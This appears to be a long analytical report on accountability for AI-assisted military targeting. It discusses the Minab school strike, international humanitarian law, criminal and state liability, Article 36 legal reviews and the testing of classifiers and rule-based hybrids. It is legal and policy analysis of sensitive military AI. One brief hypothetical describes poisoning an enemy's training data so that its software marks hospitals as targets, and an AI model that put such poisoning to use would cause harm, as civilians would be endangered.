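The public evidence points to a data fault and to the people and offices that left it in place. The mistake was in the record before Maven received it, and nothing here shows that a learned component mistook a school for a military building. It is unknown whether a model then moved the site up the list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system alone decided on the attack. It also quotes the position of Admiral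 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that humans keep the final authority. Claude's role is also unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

The number of articles about the strike can make the evidence look broader than it is. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express both base their accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry on Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on unnamed officials. The satellite pictures are independent evidence that the site had changed, but the claim that staff relied too much on Maven has no similar independent confirmation.

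The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its inquiry, which began in March. Officials said in September that the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, but Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it had released no findings by 26 November. The UN mission has published a report, which is not binding. The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike, and another on the same day in Lamerd, were war crimes. President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened, and as of September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

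### Who would have noticed?

After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. A February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was harder to trace. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked about the role of AI, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

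The official was speaking about the strikes as a group, which is weaker evidence of AI use in this strike than the confirmation Prospect attributes to Airwars. According to an earlier Airwars entry, the military acknowledged two civilian deaths in its quarterly report but did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or in Syria on the same day. Nobody can use this record to assign fault for al-Rawi's death to a model, a rule or a person. The reply is still informative, because a military that cannot tell which strikes used AI cannot compare their error rates with those of other strikes.

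The Kabul strike had led the Pentagon to add staff to prevent and investigate civilian harm. Under its 2022 action plan, they mapped where civilians were, assessed who might be present at a target and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. By the time of the Iran war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, who could not have examined a thousand targets. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have led to a warning.

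In a report dated 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) assessed how well the Pentagon had carried out the action plan. The review covered the whole programme and was not an inquiry into Minab. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found that the department had made progress until 2025, for example by creating a steering committee and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but had since been shutting down parts of the plan. Staff had left or moved to other work, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and funding had ended for a platform that stored data on civilian harm.

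Hegseth had not announced a formal decision to close the programme. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the Pentagon had asked Congress for a repeal in May 2025, and that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader that defunding the programme broke the law. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former chief of harm assessments at the Center went further than the inspector general and called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. It also reports that on the day the review appeared, the commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The defunded database could have helped to check those reports.

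## Who is legally responsible when a recommendation leads to an unlawful attack?

The UN mission found that the United States had not done "everything feasible" to verify the target in Minab. The phrase comes from Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I* (ICRC, 1977). The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but customary law binds every state to much the same duties. Proving that a strike broke those duties does not establish who is legally responsible for it. A state may owe compensation even if no one committed a crime, and a family with a valid claim may find no court that will hear it.

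### The attacker's duties

Three articles matter most to an officer who is looking at a recommendation:

- Article 50 protects people. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one.
- Article 52 protects objects. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.
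- Article 57 governs conduct. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians less. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The mislabelled drilling rig fits Article 52 awkwardly. That article's presumption covers doubt about how an object is being used, such as whether a known school is housing soldiers, whereas the officer misidentified the object itself. Article 50 fits better, because doubt about the vehicle is also doubt about whether the people working beside it are civilians.

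Software can hide such a doubt. Suppose a programmer has written this rule:

*If two labels compete, show only the one with the higher score.*

The officer then sees "launcher, 0.91" and never learns that "drilling equipment" scored 0.07. Neither article gives a percentage above which doubt counts. A score would not measure that doubt well, because it reflects how closely a picture resembles the training examples, while the officer has to judge whether the law permits an attack on these people. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* warns that users may overlook how far the probabilistic logic of these systems differs from human reasoning about norms.

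"Feasible" depends on the situation. According to the text reproduced by the UN agency WIPO, Algeria declared when it joined the treaty that the word refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. A crew with a missile approaching its ship can do less than a headquarters that has chosen to allow ten seconds per target. Better software can also make the duty stricter. If an officer can open last month's picture of the site with one click, that check is feasible, and skipping it is harder to excuse than when it took an analyst an hour.

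Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That covers the officer who approves the target and probably the staff who nominate it. It is less clear whether it covers a lawyer who wrote a general rule months before anyone considered the attack. The article's broader duty of constant care might apply to the lawyer's work, but the treaty does not explain what that duty requires of someone writing rules for software.

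### What a reasonable commander could believe

Whether an attacker broke the law depends on what they could reasonably have expected beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful just because it kills civilians. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace this principle to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. The judges did not hold him criminally responsible for destruction he had thought necessary, given the information he had at the time. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a test for proportionality in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The test is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

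An honest belief is therefore not enough if the officer made poor use of the information at hand. In the invented drone survey, only 27 per cent of the detector's flags were correct, so an officer who knew that figure could not reasonably approve a strike based on a label alone, however high its score. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if higher command has ordered its use. They also recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard.

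That recommendation matters because, under a test based on available information, a force could benefit from keeping its officers ignorant. If the testers' warning about rigs stays in an annex, the officer's belief in the label may be reasonable, even though the force as a whole knew of the problem. The duty to verify limits this excuse somewhat, because an officer who has never asked how often the label is wrong has hardly done everything feasible.

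Trabucco and Larsen reject the defence that the software recommended the target. They point out that when the military uses the Gospel, people at several levels authorise each target and the military is still obliged to verify it. They also expect accurate software to lead people to demand more certainty from commanders, which could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting of the software.

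### State responsibility

A state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is easy when a soldier approves the strike. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation "if the case demands". The soldier's approval is an act of the state even if a private contractor nominated the target.

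State responsibility suits hybrid systems well because, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes, it does not require the mental state that a criminal conviction does. The families of the rig's crew would not have to show whether the tester, the rule author or the officer was most at fault. They could argue that the force as a whole had the information to avoid the strike. Even so, legal scholars have concentrated on punishing individuals, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, which examines state responsibility instead.

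The route is weak when everyone involved did what was feasible and made an honest, reasonable mistake, because there may then be no breach and so nothing to compensate. Lawyers disagree about whether hitting a civilian in such a case violates the principle of distinction.

Enforcement is the bigger problem. A state is generally immune from suit in another country's courts for what its armed forces do in war. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, after Italian courts had allowed claims against Germany over Nazi crimes. The victims' own government can bring a claim, but it needs a court whose jurisdiction both states accept. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 and settled in 1996, when the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability. A commission under Article 90 of the Protocol can investigate serious violations,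 but only if the states concerned accept its authority, and it can publish its findings only if all of them ask it to.

### War crimes and the dispute over recklessness

A war crime requires a prohibited act and a guilty mind. Article 85 of the Protocol makes it a grave breach to "wilfully" attack civilians and cause death or serious injury. Courts disagree about what "wilfully" covers, and the answer could decide most cases that involve software.

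*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) sets out the two positions. The International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires intent and knowledge under Article 30 of its statute, so the accused must mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol is less demanding because it includes recklessness, where someone is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. It excludes ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal followed the commentary in Galić's case and others.

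The table applies both positions to the officer who approved the strike on the rig.

| The officer's state of mind | Yugoslavia tribunal | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Knows it is a civilian rig and approves | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspects a rig, accepts the risk and approves to keep up the pace | Could be guilty | Generally not guilty |
| Never looks at the picture and is unaware of any problem | Not guilty | Not guilty |
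| Checks carefully and is still deceived | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Most of the failures in the experiments and inquiries belong in the lower half of the table. An officer affected by automation bias is usually unaware of the risk, but a court that requires recklessness needs proof that the officer knew of it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when an autonomous weapon behaves unpredictably. When an officer uses decision support, prosecutors can at least ask what was on the screen and what the officer did next.

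Suppose a commander approves a target list of 100 people, knowing that each name has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and that staff will not check them. If the errors are independent, the chance that every name is correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The commander can be practically certain that the list contains civilians, while an officer who approves a single strike faces a one-in-ten risk of killing a civilian. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events.

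The defence would reply that every long campaign includes mistakes, so their statistical certainty alone cannot amount to intent. This is convincing if the force tried to identify which names were wrong, but much less so if it chose not to use a feasible check.

National military law can punish conduct that falls short of a war crime. American service members, for example, can face charges for negligent dereliction of duty. In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 people over an air attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Its investigation found breaches of the law of war but no war crime, because the hospital had been hit unintentionally. An officer who approved the strike on the rig without looking would more plausibly face a reprimand than an international war crimes trial.

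### When the commander answers

Command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Justice in Conflict traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Coco lists three elements:

1. The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, about the crime. For military commanders, the ICC's test is whether they "should have known".
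3. The superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish those responsible.

Lawyers also dispute whether the ICC requires proof that the superior's failure contributed to the crime.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) concludes that command responsibility could not cover fully autonomous weapons, mainly because a robot has no mental state and so cannot commit the crime that its commander should have prevented. A similar problem can arise with decision support, even though the subordinate is a human officer. If the officer believed a false label, the officer committed no crime, and the commander has nothing to answer for under this doctrine.

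Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander for the commander's own choices, such as allowing ten seconds per target or keeping a classifier in use after repeated warnings. Coco gives the example of a general who knows that a weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters, dismisses the concerns under pressure for results, and deploys it in a city, where it destroys a school. A court that accepts recklessness could convict the general as the main perpetrator. Article 86 of the Protocol also mentions disciplinary responsibility and applies to any "breach" by a subordinate, so a force could discipline a commander even when nobody had committed a crime.

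In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose extending the doctrine by treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would be responsible for its errors, and developers, procurement officers and operators could be too. Coco objects that control over an algorithm is fundamentally different from control over people. Software cannot be punished, so the duty to punish would have no meaning. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of effective control, since a procurement officer who bought the software years earlier cannot stop a strike.

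Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal is more useful. It would treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on it in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This standard is close to recklessness and could cover the commander who ignores warnings. It would not cover someone who never learned of the danger, which is consistent with Scharf and Bazzy's rejection of strict liability (liability without fault).

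### Developers, rule authors and companies

A developer who deliberately turns a system against civilians can be a perpetrator like anyone else. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist alters an enemy's training data so that its software marks hospitals and shelters as military targets. The enemy's staff don't know about the change, and the specialist is in effect using their system as a weapon.

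Careless developers are much harder to prosecute. Someone who helps with a crime can be guilty of aiding and abetting if the help had a substantial effect, even if they gave it years earlier and far away. Under customary law, knowing that they are assisting a crime may be enough. The ICC statute requires them to act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Under either standard, someone must have committed a crime, so an engineer whose faulty classifier led an officer into an honest mistake has not aided one.

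A person who writes a rule is in the same position as the engineer, except that the rule's purpose is explicit. Someone who writes "treat every adult man in this district as a fighter" leaves evidence of whom the force meant to attack. If officers followed that rule knowing that many of the men were civilians, the person who wrote it could be liable alongside them. By contrast, the rule that shows only the higher score looks like an ordinary design choice, and the person who wrote it may never have thought about Article 50.

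The ICC cannot try companies. *Of Code and Consequence* says a French-led proposal to give it that power failed at the conference that drafted its statute, partly because many countries' criminal law did not cover companies. Executives can still be tried as individuals. After the Second World War, a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because they knew what the SS was using it for. Few software suppliers would know as much about a particular unlawful strike.

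A civil claim for negligence does not require proof of criminal intent. But Coco notes that weapons manufacturers do not typically owe a duty of care to the people their products might harm, and American law gives the manufacturers further protection.

### Koohi and Boyle

After the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, victims' relatives sued the US government and the companies that had built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 in *Koohi v. United States*. American law lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, but not over the combat activities of its forces in time of war. The court held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as wartime even though Congress had not declared war. It applied the exception regardless of whether the crew had hit the intended target or chosen it wisely.

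The court also protected the companies. It reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that lawsuits against suppliers would undermine this principle. It therefore did not have to decide whether Aegis was badly designed. Even a perfect record of the classifier's error might be useless to the families of the rig's crew in such a court, because the exception does not depend on who made the mistake. American courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends when a contractor ignores the military's instructions.

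*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned an accident outside combat. A Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three conditions are met:

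1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A written rule meets these conditions more easily than a neural network does. If an armed force approved the rule "reject any target within 500 metres of a listed hospital", and the software does exactly that, the supplier has a strong defence. A force cannot specify the millions of weights in a classifier, and may have required only that it label 90 per cent of test pictures correctly. A court would then have to decide whether that requirement was precise enough.

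Explicit rules may therefore move responsibility for a design from the company to the government, which has its own immunity. The last condition offers some protection, because a supplier that knew its classifier confused rigs with launchers and did not warn the government would lose the *Boyle* defence. In a combat case, however, the reasoning in *Koohi* might still protect the supplier.

### Four faults, four different cases

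The available claims depend on what went wrong. The table assumes that the strike killed civilians and leaves aside immunity.

| Fault | Case against the state | Case against the officer | Case against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels a rig | Good if staff skipped a feasible check | Weak if the officer had no reason to doubt the label | A commander who knew of the error and did nothing |
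| The no-strike list is out of date | Good if the force had the new information | Weak unless the officer could see that the list was old | Whoever had to update the list, probably through discipline |
| A rule is badly drafted | Good if the rule led staff to ignore doubt | Weak if the screen hid the problem | The author or approver, if they knew whom the rule endangered |
| The officer approves without checking | Good | Possible recklessness, more likely dereliction of duty | A commander who made checking impossible |

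Responsibility is hardest to prove when the classifier mislabels an object, because nobody can identify the model weight that caused the error. Investigators would need the classifier's test results and evidence of who had read them. If the classifier had never made this mistake before, there may be no one to blame.

An outdated list leaves better evidence. Suppose a clinic sends its location to the force on 12 April, and on 20 April the software checks a list dated 3 March. Those dates show that the force had the information and did not use it. The officer's responsibility may also depend on whether the screen showed the list's date. If it did, the officer had a warning, and approving the strike without another check looks worse. If the screen showed only a green line, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed or approved the display.

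A badly drafted rule is even easier to prove, because a court can read it. The instruction to show only the higher score would be evidence that the force had decided in advance to hide some doubts from its officers. A limit of 20 expected civilian deaths would show how many its author was prepared to accept. Investigators can also run a reworded rule on the same inputs to find out whether it would have stopped the strike.

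The same clarity can divide the blame. A tester knew about the error with rigs, a lawyer approved the display rule, a commander set the pace, and an officer clicked without checking. Criminal courts generally do not combine what several people knew to establish one guilty mind. Each of the four can show that their own part was reasonable and point to a written approval from someone else. The officer may have the best excuse, because three green lines suggested that specialists had already done the checking.

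A state cannot excuse a wrongful strike by saying that the missing knowledge was in another department, because Article 91 makes the state responsible for the acts of everyone in its forces. If the force had also made one person answerable for the whole system, that person could not use this excuse either.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. When programmers wrote every rule, they or the operator could usually meet that condition. A learning machine develops its behaviour from experience, so there may be nobody who can predict what it will do or fairly take the blame.

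Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, then considered who that could be. Programmers may have warned that the system could make mistakes, and they cannot foresee everything it will do. A commander does not control a weapon that truly selects its own targets. The machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

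Sparrow's argument may still apply to decision support, even though a person chooses to attack. If the officer had ten seconds and no reason to doubt the label, blaming the officer could be as unfair as blaming Sparrow's commander. Written rules narrow the responsibility gap Matthias described, but only for the part of the system they control. The officer's mistake began in the learned part, which those rules don't control.

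One reply is that the people who created those conditions can be held responsible for them. Someone chose to use a classifier whose errors were hard to predict, and someone decided how long officers would have to check it. Like the drunk driver, they can be blamed for those earlier choices. This reply is strong for most of the faults in the table, but it fails if the force tested the classifier thoroughly, gave the officer enough time and still made a mistake.

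The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller points out that human soldiers also kill civilians by accident without committing a crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a response to Heller, explains that he thinks the accountability gap matters only if machines make it larger than it is with human soldiers alone. The comparison is sensible, but "larger" can refer to either the rate of such accidents or their total number. Suppose a force without software carries out 1,000 strikes and 3 per cent are innocent mistakes, which makes 30. With software, it carries out 5,000 strikes and the rate falls to 2 per cent, which makes 100. Although the software makes strikes more accurate, more than three times as many kill people without anyone being held responsible.

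Other critics focus on evidence. The magazine Responsible Statecraft argues that the law of war assumes an attacker can explain the facts behind a belief that a target was military, and that opaque software removes that explanation. Without it, courts cannot judge whether the belief was reasonable. This objection applies more to a purely learned system than to a hybrid with good records. Even with a purely learned system, an officer who had examined the original picture could explain what they saw.

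For decision support, a lack of evidence and enforcement is usually a bigger obstacle to accountability than the lack of a responsible person. In the Minab case, all the failures officials have described involved human decisions, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the families have no obvious court to turn to. A new theory of machine responsibility would solve neither problem. However, when a careful officer relies on a well-tested classifier that turns out to be wrong, there may be nobody who deserves punishment, even though the families have still suffered a loss.

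### Paying without proving a crime

In *War torts* (Crootof, 2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of the law of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She thinks no individual can or should be criminally liable in those cases. She proposes that states instead be liable for a "war tort" and pay for the harm, just as a company may have to compensate people its product injures even though no employee committed a crime. She compares the change to the growth of accident law during the Industrial Revolution, when new machines injured people in ways that older law handled badly.

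In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extends the proposal to other weapons and to lawful attacks. She points out that the law of war gives civilians no individual remedy, and that nobody is liable for harm that was lawful but unintended. Armed forces sometimes make condolence payments, but families cannot demand them. Under her scheme, the relatives of the rig's crew could receive compensation even if the officer had taken every feasible precaution.

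Liability could also give forces a financial reason to maintain their software. In the invented drone survey, an outdated no-strike list left about 15 more false flags than a good one. If officers approved all 15, each strike killed two civilians, and the state owed $100,000 per death, the outdated list would cost the state about $3 million per survey. Updating it would probably be cheaper. At present, a force that neglects the list saves the expense of updating it, while the people it hits bear the loss.

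A war-torts system faces serious objections. A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, especially if the sums were low. An enemy could endanger its own population to make the other side pay more. Prosecutors might also accept a payment as a substitute for investigating a commander who had acted recklessly, so the system would have to still allow criminal prosecution.

The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm when the law now requires no payment. Governments that shield themselves and their suppliers from lawsuits in their own courts have little reason to agree. If they did, a family would still have to prove whose missile hit the rig, but not why the classifier mistook the rig for a launcher.

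## What can be checked before use and reconstructed afterwards?

To prevent another strike like the one on the drilling crew, a force has to look for faults in the software before using it and keep records that let investigators trace the faults it missed. Compensating the crew's families would not prevent a similar strike.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that the review covers every rule that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law. The state must assess the system's normal or expected use, not every possible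 misuse. A state that buys a system must do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's.

No international body checks that states do this. Some states proposed one while negotiating the Protocol, but the idea did not win wide support, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025). More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but review new weapons as a matter of policy.

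A review can also approve a system with conditions. In one of Buchan's examples, an armed ground vehicle distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it travels fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can write those limits into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. In a hybrid system, engineers could also turn a condition into code:

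*If visibility is below 2 kilometres, do not nominate targets from video.*

The limit would then apply even if the officer on duty had never read the review.

### Is advice a "means or method of warfare"?

The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. Buchan uses a common definition of "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. On this view, Israel's Lavender and Gospel programs are means of warfare because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decision. The definition excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate.

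The ICRC reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Blanchard and Bruun report that it regards decision support built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and decision support that influences how a force uses its weapons as a method. In *Article 36*, Klonowska finds the status of software without a weapon unclear because definitions are missing. According to Buchan, she concludes that such software is at least a method and therefore needs review.

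American practice is narrower, since the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A US Army regulation from 1979 limited a weapon system to the weapon and the parts that directly cause injury or damage. A screen that recommends targets would fall outside that definition because it doesn't directly injure anyone. The Netherlands and Switzerland, by contrast, include a missile's targeting sensor in their review of the missile. But a lawyer who looked only at weapon systems might review a detector inside a missile and not the same detector running on a laptop at headquarters.

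Some lawyers want to move away from these categories. A 2022 essay on the ICRC's blog argues for reviewing "technologies of warfare" instead of weapons. Goussac and Liivoja support a functional approach, in which the reviewer asks whether international law regulates what the software does. This test suits the officer's green lines better, because each line stands in for part of a legal judgement. It also covers a case that Buchan's exclusion of maps could miss. A map that marks some houses as empty becomes part of the targeting process once another program uses it to estimate civilian deaths.

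### When does a change need a new review?

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, means and methods, but engineers update AI systems constantly. SIPRI's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to say when a system counts as new. Buchan considers an existing system new after a material change. Altering a program that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack an enemy's would qualify, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He also thinks a state must repeat the review when its legal obligations change. Australian guidance goes further by extending the review of autonomous weapons throughout their life, including while in service.

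In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest borrowing a standard from a manual on cyber operations. A tool would need a new legal review after "significant changes", but not after minor ones that do not affect how it works in an operation. They concede that the boundary is hard to draw in practice.

Under US Army rules, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion on a system if they modify it in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, military lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a hard case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors stop recognising the tanks, and engineers have to update the software within hours. McKee and Colclough leave open whether such retraining needs a new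 review and urge the Army to decide. They also propose that lawyers in the field do the first review, or that regional commands review modifications to a system that headquarters has already approved. Either would save time, but Buchan doubts that legal advisers on the battlefield always have the technical knowledge to judge an AI system.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting one zero changes a hospital's protected distance from 500 metres to 50. Retraining on pictures of tanks covered in tyres leaves the intended use unchanged, but the new version might start to label lorries carrying scrap tyres as tanks. A force could apply the idea of a material change as follows:

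| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Staff add a newly found clinic to the no-strike list | Record it; no new review |
| Someone cuts the protected distance from 500 to 50 metres | New legal review |
| Engineers retrain the classifier on tanks with tyres | Repeat all tests; new review if more civilian objects are mislabelled |
| A commander wants to use a vehicle detector to find people | New legal review |

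The third row is the hardest to apply because no one knows whether the new version's effects have changed until someone tests it, so the lawyer depends on the testers.

### Proving the rules

Testers can check a small set of written rules completely. For example, one rule in Solanki and colleagues' checkpoint requires at least one device at each of the four gates. If there are six devices and each must stand at one of the gates, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible arrangements, and 1,560 of them cover every gate. A tester can run all 4,096 in a moment and confirm that the program rejects exactly the 2,536 that leave a gate without a device.

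Most systems have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Engineers can instead write a formal proof, a chain of logical steps that covers every input at once and that a computer can check. The same methods can expose contradictions, such as checkpoint rules that both permit and forbid leaving a gate empty during a confirmed threat.

A proof about a no-strike check might establish the following:

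*For every target, if its stored coordinates are within 500 metres of a listed hospital, the program rejects it.*

The proof covers only stored coordinates and listed hospitals. It would remain valid even if the force bombed an unlisted clinic, or if a target stood 470 metres from a listed hospital but a 60-metre error in its coordinates put it at 530. Engineers could raise the limit to 560 metres and prove that no target within 500 metres of a correctly listed hospital gets through, provided that the location error never exceeds 60 metres. They cannot prove that condition by logic, so they have to measure the error in the field.

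Similarly, even a perfect proof that the program nominates only objects with a permitted label would not have saved the rig, because its label was permitted.

### Sampling the learned part

Testers cannot give a comparable proof that a classifier recognises every drilling rig, because nobody can write down what every rig looks like in every picture. Instead, they run the classifier on a sample of pictures and estimate how often it fails.

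If a classifier labels 300 test pictures without an error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 1 per cent. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have only a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of such a result. One error in the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. At 5,000 recommendations a day, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 50 errors daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without an error.

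The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred frames from one flight over the same few vehicles are closer to a handful of independent trials than to 300. Good results from a desert in summer are weak evidence of how the system will perform in a town in winter, or against an enemy that has since changed how its tanks look.

An overall figure can also hide a dangerous weakness on one kind of object. If only three of the 300 pictures showed drilling rigs, three correct answers would be compatible with an error rate on rigs as high as 63 per cent. Because rigs resemble launchers, testers need many more pictures of rigs, even though rigs are rare in the field.

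Test results strictly apply only to the version tested. A force that retrains its classifier every week needs a large set of test pictures and a way to run the tests automatically. It also needs new pictures from time to time, because engineers who keep adjusting a model against the same test may improve its score without improving its performance elsewhere.

SIPRI argues that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims, or access to outside testers they trust. Suppliers often hold the most data, but Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and commercial secrecy can prevent them from sharing it with the state. A force would therefore benefit from agreeing on access to the data before it signs a contract.

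### Testing the whole hybrid

Testing the rules and the classifier separately misses faults that arise between them, such as a threshold that turns a doubtful score into a firm fact. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) tested complete systems, built with the Scallop language, in which the network and the rules are trained together. The tests covered images and sound, and examined how well the systems resisted hostile inputs, whether their confidence scores matched their accuracy, whether they worked equally well for different users, and how easily people could detect wrong solutions.

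The hybrids did better, but "not across the board". They had an advantage where engineers had defined arithmetic operations and the inputs were so large and complex that an ordinary network struggled to learn the reasoning. A targeting aid also has large and complex inputs, but much of the difficulty is in recognising objects, which arithmetic rules cannot do. A buyer should therefore ask for test results on the task in question rather than assume that a hybrid is safer.

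DARPA's ANSR programme (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) is meant to produce hybrids that deserve more confidence. Hagos and Rawat see possible uses in autonomous systems, intelligence analysis, cyber defence and mission planning. DARPA has described a trustworthy system as one that meets three criteria:

- It withstands changes in its inputs, including hostile ones.
- It comes with a method for gathering and analysing evidence about safety and risk.
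- It behaves predictably when judged against a specification.

Hagos and Rawat wrote in 2024 that the programme was still at an early stage, so their belief that it could revolutionise military AI was a forecast. The third criterion raises the same problem as the proof about hospitals. A specification can include the rule "never nominate a civilian object", but a program can check only whether the object is labelled civilian. The most useful result for a headquarters would be a count of false recommendations on unfamiliar objects with the rules switched on, compared with the count when they are off.

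### TNO's feedback loop

Tests before use cannot anticipate everything, so Elands and colleagues propose a process that continues throughout a system's life. They call it the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. It consists of four loops, one inside another, and each larger loop limits what the smaller ones can do:

| Loop | Main participants | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legislators, lawyers and ethicists | Laws, policies and guiding principles |
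| Design | Designers and developers | How people and the system share control |
| Configuration | End users | Constraints and restrictions for a particular use |
| Operation | End users | Who or what does each task during the mission |

A team representing all these groups assesses the risks of unintended harm from one system in one setting, defines the goals and values, and decides whether to use a harm model. It then tests the result, for example in simulations, and judges whether people would have meaningful control. If so, the system can enter service, and the team rechecks it periodically. Problems in operation can send the work back to any of the larger loops.

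The UN compound under drone attack is the researchers' own example. People in the governance and design loops had decided that the automatic defences must not attack drones flying above people. When the commander lost her live picture and switched to automatic, she was acting in the configuration and operation loops. Refugees who reach the compound then report that insurgents are gathering heavy vehicles, including rocket artillery, in the village. The commander must decide whether to send her drone to look, even though the defences need the drone to avoid hitting people.

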